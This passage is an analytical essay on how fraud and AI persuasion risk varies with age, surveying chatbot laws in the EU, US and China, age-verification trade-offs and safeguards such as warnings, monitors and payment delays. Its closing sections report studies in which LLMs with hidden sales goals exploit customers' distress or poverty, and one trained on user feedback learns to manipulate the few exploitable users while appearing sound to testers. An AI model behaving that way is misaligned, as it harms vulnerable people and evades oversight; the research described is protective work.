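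A behavioural experiment with participants from the same Rush research programme came closer to real fraud. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (2023), Lei Yu, Gary Mottola and colleagues posed as an invented government agency and contacted 644 people, with an average age of about 85, by post, email and phone.

| Response | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not engage | 441 | 68.5% |
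| Engaged but voiced doubts | 97 | 15.1% |
| Engaged without voicing doubts | 106 | 16.5% |

More than four-fifths of the very old participants either ignored the approach or questioned it. Those who engaged but voiced doubts had the best cognitive scores and knew the most about finance, so answering a scammer doesn't always mean someone is vulnerable. Those who went along with it had the lowest awareness of scams. Some of the people who didn't engage may just have missed the messages, so the experiment probably overstates how many recognized the scam.

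People over 65 vary widely in cognitive health. Jennifer Manly and colleagues estimated in 2022 that about 10% of Americans aged 65 and over had dementia and another 22% had mild cognitive impairment. Dementia affected 3% of those aged 65 to 69 and 35% of those aged 90 and over. Trials that recruit healthy volunteers mostly study the other two-thirds, who have neither condition. Among older people without cognitive impairment who live at home, about one in 18 is defrauded each year, according to a 2017 meta-analysis by David Burnes and colleagues.

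Age may also weaken people's sense that someone is untrustworthy. In *Neural and behavioral bases of age differences in perceptions of trust* (2012), Elizabeth Castle, Shelley Taylor and colleagues showed people photographs of faces. Older and younger adults agreed about the trustworthy-looking faces, but older adults rated the untrustworthy-looking ones as more trustworthy and approachable than younger adults did. I'd give this less weight than cognitive decline, because faces are a poor guide to honesty and text scams don't show one.

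Isolated people have no friend to tell them to hang up on a scammer. In a study of about 4,400 older Americans by Peter Lichtenberg and colleagues (2013), 14% of those who were both highly depressed and low in social fulfilment reported being defrauded over five years, compared with 4.1% of the others. Being defrauded could itself make people depressed and withdrawn, but the result fits reports to the FTC from victims of impersonation scams, who say threats of legal action made them act before they could consult anyone. Loneliness is common among both the very old and people in their twenties, who generally have less money to lose.

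Older people usually also have less time to recover. Someone who loses $38,500 at 30 has about 35 working years to replace it, while a retired 75-year-old who loses the same amount usually has to live on less.

### Expected loss at two ages

The earlier example of a student and a retired homeowner assumed that both were equally likely to fall for each scam. The same calculation can also let that chance vary with age:

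expected loss = attempts × chance of success × size of loss

The table applies it to a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old. The attempts and chances are assumptions. They make the older person half as likely to fall for a scam, in line with the congressional report, and give the 70-year-old a 5% chance of a loss each year, close to Burnes and colleagues' estimate. The loss sizes come from the FTC medians for 2024 and the FBI averages for 2025.

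| | Age 25 | Age 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year (assumed) | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds (assumed) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Median loss | $417 | $1,000 |
| Expected yearly loss, using the median | $42 | $50 |
| Average loss | $5,000 | $38,500 |
| Expected yearly loss, using the average | $500 | $1,925 |

A 25-year-old and a 70-year-old look almost equally exposed to harm if we use the median loss, but the older person's expected loss is nearly four times as large if we use the average. The average is the right figure here because the median leaves out the rare losses that ruin people. With these averages, expected losses would be equal only if a 70-year-old fell for scams about an eighth as often as a 25-year-old.

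The dollar amounts are probably too high, since people with large losses are more likely to complain to the FBI. If that inflates both age groups' average losses by the same proportion, the ratio between them stays the same.

Now suppose that nine in ten 70-year-olds have a 1 in 4,000 chance of falling for each attempt, and the remaining tenth, whose memory and judgement are failing, have an 11 in 4,000 chance. The average is still 1 in 2,000. Most 70-year-olds would then be a quarter as likely as the 25-year-old to fall for an attempt, while the high-risk tenth would be almost three times as likely. That tenth would lose about $10,600 each a year on average. But even the other nine-tenths would lose about $960 each, nearly twice as much as the 25-year-old, because they have more money to take.

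## Laws and product rules that protect people by age

Fraud losses grow with age, but most government rules on chatbots set a single age threshold of 18 and treat all adults alike. The main exceptions are a European ban that can apply at any age and a Chinese regulation with separate provisions for minors and the elderly.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who gets extra protection | Pattern of risk it fits |
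|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | In force | People who are vulnerable because of age, disability or a social or economic situation | High at either end of life |
| California's SB 243 | In force | Users the company knows are under 18 | Higher before 18, but present in adults |
| GUARD Act (US) | Approved by a Senate committee, not law | Everyone under 18 | Too high before 18, mostly acceptable afterwards |
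| China's Measures on human-like AI | In force | Under-14s, under-18s and the elderly | Highest in childhood, raised again in old age |

### Europe's ban has no fixed age

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act has banned selling, deploying or using an AI system that exploits a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The system must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A practice must meet every condition to break the law, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains, but nobody has to prove that the company intended the effect.

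Article 5(1)(a) bans manipulative or deceptive techniques for people of all ages, but only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Article 5(1)(b) doesn't include that wording, so a case about a child or a confused pensioner should be somewhat easier to prove.

The European Commission published guidelines on both bans in 2025. They aren't binding, but they show how the Commission interprets the law. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and whether it is significant depends partly on how severe and lasting it is and how vulnerable the victims are. So a loss of €2,000 could be significant for a pensioner with no other savings but not for a well-paid engineer.

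One example in the guidelines is an AI toy that encourages children to attempt dangerous challenges for rewards. The law firm DAC Beachcroft reports another, a system that exploits older people's reduced cognitive capacity to sell them expensive medical treatments. Both products take advantage of a weakness linked to age. The ban would be harder to apply to a chatbot that recommended the same treatment to everyone, even if older people bought more of it.

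The guidelines leave loneliness out of Article 5(1)(b) because anyone can experience it. A company that exploits a lonely 45-year-old could still break Article 5(1)(a), but the regulator would have to meet the stricter test. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, interprets both bans as protecting people's ability to make autonomous decisions, an aim that applies at any age.

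### California protects the minors a company knows about

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, but not ordinary customer-service bots. Some of its duties protect users of all ages. Companies must tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must also have a procedure for handling talk of suicide, which includes referring the user to a crisis service.

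Other duties apply only when the company knows a user is a minor. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) explains that companies must always tell these users they are talking to AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Companies must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from showing them sexually explicit images or encouraging them to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

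Because the law uses the word "knows", a company that hasn't found out that a user is 15 has only the same duties to them as to an adult, so it has little reason to ask. Another California law, AB 1043, was written to close part of this gap from January 2027. Setting up a phone or computer would include entering the user's age, and the device would pass an age band to apps. The apps' developers would then count as knowing the user's age band.

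### The GUARD Act would ban companions for minors

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) would go further and bar everyone under 18 from companion chatbots. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by his office. The committee sent an amended version to the full Senate on 11 May, but the full Senate does not appear to have voted on it by early December. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

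The amended bill defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a lasting relationship or emotional interaction, for example by expressing affection or by presenting itself as a character. Companies that make companions would have to freeze existing accounts until each user proved they were an adult, and recheck ages periodically. Typing in a birth date would not be enough. Companies could face a civil penalty of up to $250,000 for each violation.

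The bill's findings cite the "developmental vulnerabilities of minors" to justify these measures. But the first version protected adults more than the one the committee approved. It would have fined companies that knowingly or recklessly offered a chatbot that encouraged suicide, whatever the user's age, while the amended offence covers only minors. The first version would also have required chatbots to remind all users every 30 minutes that they were not human. The amended version would require this disclosure only at the start of each conversation.

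In return, adults would face fewer age checks, because the amended bill requires age verification only for companion chatbots, while the original required it for every chatbot. The amended bill would still bar all chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, such as financial advisers, which matters for adults with savings.

Congress is considering other bills. The House passed the KIDS Act 267 to 117 in June, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). It would require parental controls on several kinds of online service, including AI chatbots, but key senators oppose it as too weak. The Senate Commerce Committee has approved a separate CHATBOT Act, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported in November that senators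 hoped to use the annual defence bill to pass a measure making it easier for victims of online sexual abuse to sue platforms.

States are acting on their own. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. New York's legislature passed S 9051 in June, which would ban companion chatbots for under-18s and set fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The bill then needed the governor's signature.

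### China also protects the elderly

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the measures exclude work assistants, educational services and other tools that don't provide such interaction.

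Their strictest provisions are for minors. Companies may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or a virtual relative, and need a parent's or guardian's consent before offering under-14s any other service of this kind. They must also identify minors and switch them to a special mode with time limits. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, block particular characters and limit spending.

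Article 15 sets much milder requirements for elderly users. Companies must guide them towards healthy use, show them prominent safety warnings and respond promptly when they ask for help. The Measures don't define "elderly", though China's law on older people's rights uses 60 as the threshold. Companies have a general duty to ask all users for their age, but the Measures don't otherwise require them to find out which adult users are old.

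An earlier draft would have banned services from simulating an older user's family members, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. The final version dropped that ban, and the government now encourages companionship services for the elderly, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The ban would have prevented scams in which a chatbot poses as a son who needs money, but it would also have prevented a lonely widow from choosing to talk to a virtual daughter.

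Older people may benefit more from the provisions that protect everyone. The full text, translated by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (2026), bans companies from using psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. If a company discovers that a user is clearly facing a major financial loss, or has just suffered one, it must step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. This duty addresses large financial losses, which are more common later in life.

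Companies also have to let people leave when they ask to, without prolonging the conversation, which should rule out the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues tested. Another rule requires a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Even the heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged about 28 minutes a day, so many dependent users may never see the reminder.

In *Precise Regulation of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services*, the legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the Measures for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable and recommend also considering people's mental state. Their proposal would cover a severely depressed 40-year-old, but companies would have to collect or infer health information to apply it. Fines under the Measures are also small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000).

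### What companies do, and what states accuse OpenAI of

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with them in November 2025. Younger users can still make stories and other content. Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns for the GUARD Act, cites the company as already doing what the bill would require.

OpenAI still lets teenagers use ChatGPT but gives them a more restricted version. In January 2026 it began estimating whether each user is under 18 from signals such as account age, usage patterns and the times they are active. If the system flags a user as possibly under 18, ChatGPT limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic role-play and some other content. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging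 ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI added ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stronger guardrails and parental controls.

Neither company appears to have special settings for older users. OpenAI has worked with AARP to teach people to use ChatGPT and spot scams. This training may be useful, but it doesn't change the product for older users.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. Bernard and Hendrix note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the states share lawyers and that the complaints contain large identical passages. OpenAI replied that its age-specific protections lead the industry and that no system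 can be perfect.

The allegations also concern adults. The states accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then reinforcing their delusions and giving them dangerous medical advice. The headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) refers to harm to children and deception of adults. The states are suing under consumer-protection law, which covers buyers of any age, so a victory could force changes for adults without any age check. The courts have not yet ruled on the allegations.

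### How companies establish age

The cheapest way to check users' ages is to ask them. They don't have to show their face or documents, but children can lie. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, found in 2022 that about a third of 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile had one that gave an adult's age. The GUARD Act would therefore not accept a typed birth date by itself.

Identity documents are much more accurate, provided that the person showing one is its owner. The amended GUARD Act would accept these documents, or age information that a bank, app store or phone maker had taken from them. The main drawback is the risk to privacy, because a theft of documents can't be undone. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor that handled age appeals. The bill would limit what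 data companies collect and bar them from selling it, but this wouldn't help users whose documents had already been stolen.

Companies can also estimate age from a face. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported in 2024 that the best program it tested on visa photographs was wrong by 3.1 years on average. If its errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 3.9 years (3.1 × √(π/2)). A service that admitted everyone with an estimated age of 18 or over would then let in about 45% of people aged seventeen and a half.

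Setting the cut-off at 25 would let in only about 3% of them. But it would also turn away about 85% of people who had just turned 21, and 10% of 30-year-olds, until they proved their age in another way. Every cut-off involves this trade-off, and it is worst for people aged 18 to 25, who may be unusually open to influence.

When a company infers age from behaviour, most users don't have to show their face or an identity document, but the company has to analyse how they use the product. In March 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's system had classified about 12% of minors as adults. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are minors and that the system also mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It would miss 12 minors and restrict the other 88, along with 45 adults, so about a third of the people asked to prove their age would be adults.

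Laws can push companies towards such checks even without requiring them. Roll Call quotes Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, who expects the KIDS Act to do this because services would need to know which users are teenagers to avoid liability.

Age checks could also identify older users, since a passport gives a date of birth. But systems designed to protect privacy often report only whether a person is over 18. The GUARD Act would limit companies to the data they need to establish that a user is an adult or to comply with the bill. Companies that followed this limit strictly would not learn which adults are older, so they could not use the checks to protect them.

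### Why the law draws a line at 18

A legal age limit of 18 can make sense even if susceptibility doesn't drop on a person's eighteenth birthday. In *Roper v. Simmons*, the 2005 case that ended the death penalty for crimes committed by minors, the US Supreme Court accepted that the qualities of youth don't disappear at 18. It chose that age because society already uses it for many purposes. A fixed age is also easy to apply, whereas testing each person's maturity would be expensive and open to abuse.

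Minors also have a different legal status. In most of the United States they can cancel most contracts they sign, and they can't vote. A ban on companion chatbots would add to the limits a 16-year-old already has and will soon outgrow, while the same ban for people over 70 would permanently take away a choice they had been free to make.

Another reason to set rules by age is that parents have authority over their children that nobody normally has over a competent adult. Parental controls and China's consent rule for under-14s rely on this authority. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, prefers parental controls to blanket bans and age verification, arguing that children should keep access to useful tools. But parents disagree about what is good for children, and Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every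 Family*, objects to Congress deciding this for them.

Adults' freedom may be the strongest reason to end these protections at 18. In the United States, the Constitution protects some of that freedom. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled that states may keep some sexual material from minors even if adults have a right to buy it. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check users' ages. These rulings are good support for age limits on sexual chatbots.

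They give less support to a ban on friendly conversation. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, who have free-speech rights too. Companies could argue that a companion chatbot is more like a game than like pornography. Lawmakers could reply that a product that responds to a lonely child's confessions is different from both, but the court hasn't ruled on that.

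Other countries may weigh freedom and protection differently. *Value Embedding and Procedural Defence* (Xin, 2026) compares the draft of China's Measures with laws in New York and California. It concludes that the American laws let people decide how close to get to a chatbot and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, while China's approach treats users as vulnerable in the relationship itself.

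Adults can lose some of their freedom to decide when they can no longer manage their affairs, but courts normally judge this one person at a time. An age limit would be much less precise. Manly and colleagues estimate that about a third of Americans aged 65 and over have dementia or mild cognitive impairment, so a ban for the whole age group would restrict about two unimpaired people for each person with either condition. The warnings and help that China requires for older users are easier to justify, because people who don't need them can ignore them.

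## Whom to protect when risk does not fall steadily with age

A safeguard that covers only certain ages misses harm to everyone else, and how much it misses depends on how many people it leaves out as well as how vulnerable they are. If most users are between 18 and 64, even a low rate of harm among them can add up to more total harm than minors suffer.

### How much harm each rule would prevent

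Suppose 20% of a chatbot's users are under 18, 62% are 18 to 64 and 18% are 65 or over. Suppose also that persuasion by the chatbot seriously harms 6% of the minors, 2% of the middle group and 5% of the oldest group each year. These invented rates combine how often people meet harmful persuasion, how easily they give in and how much they have to lose. Out of every 100 users, 3.34 would be seriously harmed each year: 1.2 minors, 1.24 people aged 18 to 64 and 0.9 people aged 65 or over.

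For each group that a safeguard covers:

harm prevented = share of users × harm rate × reduction in harm

A safeguard that halves harm would prevent 18% of all harm if it covered only minors, 31% if it also covered people over 65, and 50% if it covered everyone. The adults in between have the lowest rate of harm but suffer 37% of the total, the largest share of the three groups.

But covering the middle group is less efficient. To prevent one case of harm, the safeguard has to cover about 33 minors, 40 older people, or 100 people aged 18 to 64. Doctors use a similar figure, the number needed to treat. As *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* explains, this number is lower when the outcome is common, which is the main argument for concentrating on people at high risk.

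The table repeats the calculation for two other profiles with almost the same total harm.

| Profile | Harm rate (under 18, 18–64, 65+) | Prevented, minors only | Prevented, minors and 65+ | Prevented, everyone | People covered per harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 6%, 2%, 5% | 18% | 31% | 50% | 33, 100, 40 |
| Falling | 8%, 2.5%, 1% | 24% | 27% | 50% | 25, 80, 200 |
| Flat | 3.34% at every age | 10% | 19% | 50% | 60 at every age |

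Even in the falling profile, where minors are harmed eight times as often as people over 65, minors suffer slightly less than half of the total harm. To suffer more than half, they would have to be harmed at over four times the average adult's rate if they are a fifth of users, or over nine times if they are a tenth. Protecting minors therefore covers most of the risk only if they are harmed far more often than adults, and a steady decline with age isn't enough by itself. Research on minors hasn't established a gap that large for chatbots.

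Universal safeguards may have to be milder than those for minors, since adults won't accept everything that parents accept for their children. But in the U-shaped example, a universal measure that cut harm by just 18% would prevent as much harm as one that halved it for minors alone.

Who a safeguard should cover also depends on how much it burdens each person. A reminder that takes five minutes a year would take people aged 18 to 64 about eight hours in total for each harm it prevented, which is well worth it if the harm is an emptied bank account. A ban on companion chatbots would take them away from 100 people to prevent one harm, and some of those people may value them a great deal. So safeguards that ask little of people should usually cover everyone, while more burdensome ones should be limited to groups at much higher risk.

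### Many people at low risk

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued in 1985 that many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. In one of his examples, Down's syndrome, mothers aged 40 and over had about 20 times the risk of mothers under 30, but they had only 1% of all babies and 13% of those with the syndrome. Mothers under 30 had 51% of the babies with the syndrome, because they had 78% of all babies.

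Walsh, Wallace and colleagues, in *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, found the same pattern over 29 years of follow-up. Most cases of dementia arose among people doctors would have considered at normal risk, and most people at high risk never developed it.

Covering everyone is not always the better choice. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* points out that targeting can be more efficient when a high-risk group accounts for many of the cases. Harm from persuasion may be widespread or concentrated, depending on how it is measured. Fraud victims, for example, are spread widely, but the money lost is concentrated among fewer people.

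Rose also saw a drawback in covering everyone, because each person gains very little. If a safeguard halves a 2% yearly risk, 99 of every 100 people it covers get no benefit that year, so even a small side effect could outweigh the good it does. He was therefore more willing to presume a measure safe if it removed a harmful exposure than if it added something new. By that reasoning, removing a companion app's pleas to stay needs less proof of safety than adding a warning, which might make people doubt true answers as well as false ones.

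### Age as a stand-in for vulnerability

Age is a good basis for protection only if differences in susceptibility between age groups are large relative to the differences within them. Suppose susceptibility follows a bell curve with the same spread among minors and adults, and minors are on average 0.3 standard deviations more susceptible. Age group would then account for about 1.4% of the variation in susceptibility, close to the 1% that age explained in the 2021 study of young people's choices.

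If minors are again a fifth of users, they would make up 29% of the most susceptible tenth. A rule covering only minors would miss seven in ten of the people who most need protection, and 85% of the minors it covered would not be in that tenth. Even if minors were on average a full standard deviation more susceptible than adults, adults would make up about 45% of the most susceptible tenth.

A person's susceptibility also changes from question to question, as the role of confidence and difficulty in Tamura and colleagues' experiment suggests. A retired electrician may recognize a false claim about wiring but accept one about annuities, and neither age nor any other fixed label captures that difference.

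Age is a poor way to find the people who are easiest to persuade, but it is still simpler to check than a state of mind, and it suits rules that depend on a parent's authority.

### Looking for signs of trouble

A chatbot could instead give extra protection to people of any age who seem to be in trouble, based on signs such as very heavy use, distress, confusion or isolation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examined real conversations with LLMs, found that severely vulnerable users often disclosed several crises at once, such as abuse, financial collapse and failing health. Other users described romances with an AI, including anniversaries, and said it was their only emotional support. A system that looked for several of these signs together would probably raise fewer false alarms than one that reacted to a single bad day.

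To compare this with an age limit, suppose that 5% of users are in a vulnerable state and 25% of them come to harm each year, while the total stays at 33.4 harms per 1,000 users. A detector that recognises 80% of vulnerable users and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag about 88 of every 1,000 users. Halving harm among everyone flagged would prevent 17% of the total, almost as much as the rule for minors, and would cover fewer than half as many people.

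But 48 of those 88 people would not be vulnerable. The detector would also miss people who show no distress, such as a cheerful 60-year-old moving a pension into a fake fund.

A chatbot can recognise that a user is distressed and still respond badly. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) tested three commercial models in 900 sessions in which a distressed user asked for help choosing a luxury product as a source of self-esteem. The models often agreed that the world was unkind to people without status, advised against the purchase, and then gave detailed help with it. A safeguard based on a user's state therefore has to specify what the chatbot must do next. For example, it could require the chatbot to stop recommending purchases until the next day, or to suggest that the user call someone they trust.

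### Protections that cover everyone

Limits on manipulative design don't require a company to know anything about the user. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, divide manipulative chatbot behaviour into three kinds: shaping what users believe, keeping them in the conversation, and steering their choices. Regulators could limit each kind, for example by banning invented evidence, pleas to stay when a user says goodbye, and paid product recommendations that don't name the sponsor.

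Accuracy rules have a further advantage, because they weaken false arguments more than true ones, as Costello and colleagues found with conspiracy theories.

Payment delays could also cover all ages. A bank or chatbot could hold any large payment to a new recipient for a day, which would give the sender time to ask someone about it. The size of the payment would trigger the delay, so nobody would need to judge whether the sender was old, lonely or confused. The trials described below did not test delays, so the benefit of a delay is still inferred from how scammers rush their victims.

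Disclosure is the easiest protection to require, but its effect depends on what is disclosed. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for a policy. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The arguments raised support by 9.7 points on average. The labels made no significant difference to this effect, although nearly everyone believed the labels.

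Older participants responded about 3 points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. That comparison overstates the effect a labelling law would have, since the law would usually leave human-written messages unlabelled. The overall difference between the AI label and no label was only 0.1 points.

Telling people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them works much better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to an LLM about politics, some participants saw a short warning that people can instruct LLMs to persuade or manipulate, and that the answers may present only one side. The warning cut attitude change by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. It did not significantly lower general trust in generative AI.

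Telling people which way the model would argue, in addition to giving them a general warning, made no detectable difference. A general warning may therefore be enough. This helps because a company that hides its aims is unlikely to state them in a warning. But people in an experiment see the warning once, and someone who sees it every day may stop reading it. The experiments also didn't test whether the warning makes people resist good advice.

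### Flags, second opinions and training

Warnings can also appear during a conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from an LLM with a harmful hidden aim, such as promoting risky investments to someone who asked about saving. About half saw labels under manipulative replies and could open an explanation of the tactic. The beliefs of those who saw the labels moved 3.3 points towards the hidden aim, compared with 15.3 for the others.

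This result is impressive, but the labels had an unrealistic advantage because the manipulative LLM planned its tactic before each reply and the interface read the plan. When the researchers tried to detect tactics from the text alone, an LLM classifier hardly agreed with human judges, who agreed with one another only moderately.

A second AI that sees only the conversation can still help protect users. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 120 people who made four decisions, including whom to hire and where to invest. An LLM with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4% of the time, but only 30.4% when a second model monitored the conversation and privately warned the user. The second model was weaker than the first, so a model that protects users may not need to be as capable as the one manipulating them.

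When the first LLM was honest, the private warnings reduced the share of people who made the right choice by 8.6 percentage points. In the investment task, the watching model sometimes treated sound advice about expected returns as manipulation. If only one adviser in 20 were manipulative, then in 1,000 decisions the warnings would prevent about 18 successful manipulations but cause about 82 people who had received honest advice to choose wrongly. The warnings make much more sense for large payments to strangers than for everyday questions.

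Training people in advance has similar limits. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), some of the 274 participants spent about 15 minutes on a game in which they played an LLM going through its training, while the others watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then met a persuasive chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, solicited money for no good reason or recommended a hotel. Players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than the video group. If half of the video group had been persuaded, about 37% of the players would have been.

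The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from 4% to 65%. Persuasion also fell in the charity task, so the game seems to have made people harder to persuade in general, but they need to be able to tell good requests from bad ones.

None of these trials was designed to compare ages, and the ones with the most striking results included few older people. Only 14 of Smith and colleagues' participants were 66 or older, and the average age in Wachowiak and colleagues' study was 29.6. The large benefits may not carry over to 80-year-olds, who might find a second stream of messages distracting.

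More evidence on older people comes from training against ordinary misinformation. Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, studied 19,735 people aged 45 and over. Videos of up to 50 seconds explained three manipulation tactics, such as blaming a complicated problem on a single group. The videos improved viewers' recognition of those tactics by only 0.14 to 0.38 standard deviations, and improved their judgement of how manipulative a post was by even less. Viewers also became more likely to see a tactic in harmless posts.

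One of the 20-second videos improved those judgements only among the younger participants. Two of the longer videos improved recognition of tactics only among people with more education. A measure offered to everyone can therefore widen the gap between those who need help and those who don't. Rules about what chatbots may do are less likely to widen it, because users don't have to learn anything to benefit.

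Longer courses look more promising for older adults. The review *Effectiveness of Interventions for Addressing Digital Exclusion in Older Adults* describes a study of an online course, MediaWise for Seniors, in 381 people aged 60 and over. Those who took the course went from judging 64% of headlines correctly to 85%, while the comparison group went from 55% to 57%. The groups differed at the start, perhaps because keener learners chose the course, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gain. In *Ability to Detect Digital Risks*, a digital-safety course improved one of the measured skills in older adults, regardless of their dementia risk. That is encouraging for the people most likely to need help, though the study measured answers to simulated situations, not losses.

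It is less clear whether such skills last in everyday use. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* notes that companies have given millions of people this kind of training with surprisingly little evidence that it works outside experiments.

### Objections to singling people out

Treating everyone over 65 as easily fooled would be wrong about most of them. In the U-shaped example, 95 of every 100 older users come to no harm in a given year, and older adults usually judge headlines at least as well as younger ones. Telling older people that they are gullible might also make them more so, if people who doubt their own judgement are easier to sway. This is speculative but would be easy to test.

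Companies can avoid much of the paternalism by letting people choose their own protections. A healthy 68-year-old could limit how much a chatbot may help them spend, or require a daughter's approval for large payments, and decide when those settings can change. But the people at highest risk may never turn such settings on, so optional settings can't replace default protections.

Safeguards based on a user's state raise a different problem, because the system has to analyse private conversations to detect that state. Dockweiler, Westfeld and Schulenkorf (2026), in *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*, warn that LLMs can infer things users never disclosed, including their mood and income, and keep updating these inferences during the conversation. Users who know that a chatbot checks for distress may also stop confiding in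 it or switch to one without safeguards.

Dockweiler and colleagues add that software tends to treat vulnerability as a trait of the individual. A chatbot might record that a widow is lonely and speak to her more gently, but it can't reopen the day centre where she used to meet people. If a council treated the chatbot as a substitute for the centre, she could be worse off.

The most serious objection is that a system able to recognise vulnerability can exploit it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an LLM to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users could be won over by harmful advice, the model learned to identify them and encouraged their self-destructive wishes. It behaved properly with the rest, so someone testing it as an ordinary user would have found little wrong.

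Recent commercial models can do something similar without any special training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, first asked 15 models to choose between two options, such as a $420 refund and a $150 travel voucher. They then secretly instructed each model to promote the option it had rejected. Some customers said they were short of money or too anxious to think, while others said the opposite. The researchers measured how much more often the instruction led a model to use the customer's situation as a sales argument:

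targeting = increase with vulnerable customers − increase with other customers

Twelve of the 15 models targeted distress or money trouble. The average was 6.7 percentage points for distress and 10.4 for money trouble in the nine models with downloadable weights, and about 20 for each in the newest Gemini model. One model told a customer to take the smaller voucher because money was tight. Nobody had instructed the models to exploit anyone's troubles. The experiment measured only what the models wrote, so it doesn't show how many customers would have followed the advice.

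This weakens the case against building detectors, since ordinary chatbots can already recognise and exploit vulnerability. The same ability can also protect people. GPT-5.4-mini was less likely to exploit customers who were short of money than those who weren't, and advised one not to buy the seat selection it was supposed to sell. The important thing is what the system is allowed to do with the information. A company could withhold a distress flag from sales and advertising systems, delete it after the conversation, and let it trigger only a fixed list of protections.

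Outsiders would have trouble checking that a company followed such rules. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that distinguished exploitative sales pitches from ordinary ones with 83% accuracy when given both the customer's message and the reply. But the detectors missed more of the exploitative pitches aimed at vulnerable customers, perhaps because sympathetic and manipulative sentences share many words.

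Judging whether a pitch came from a secret instruction was even harder when the instruction also required the model to sound neutral. Two human judges were right in about 56% and 66% of these cases, where guessing would give 50%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require businesses to register the commercial goals they give their chatbots. An inspector could then look up the goal and test the chatbot while posing as a customer who is anxious, broke or alone.
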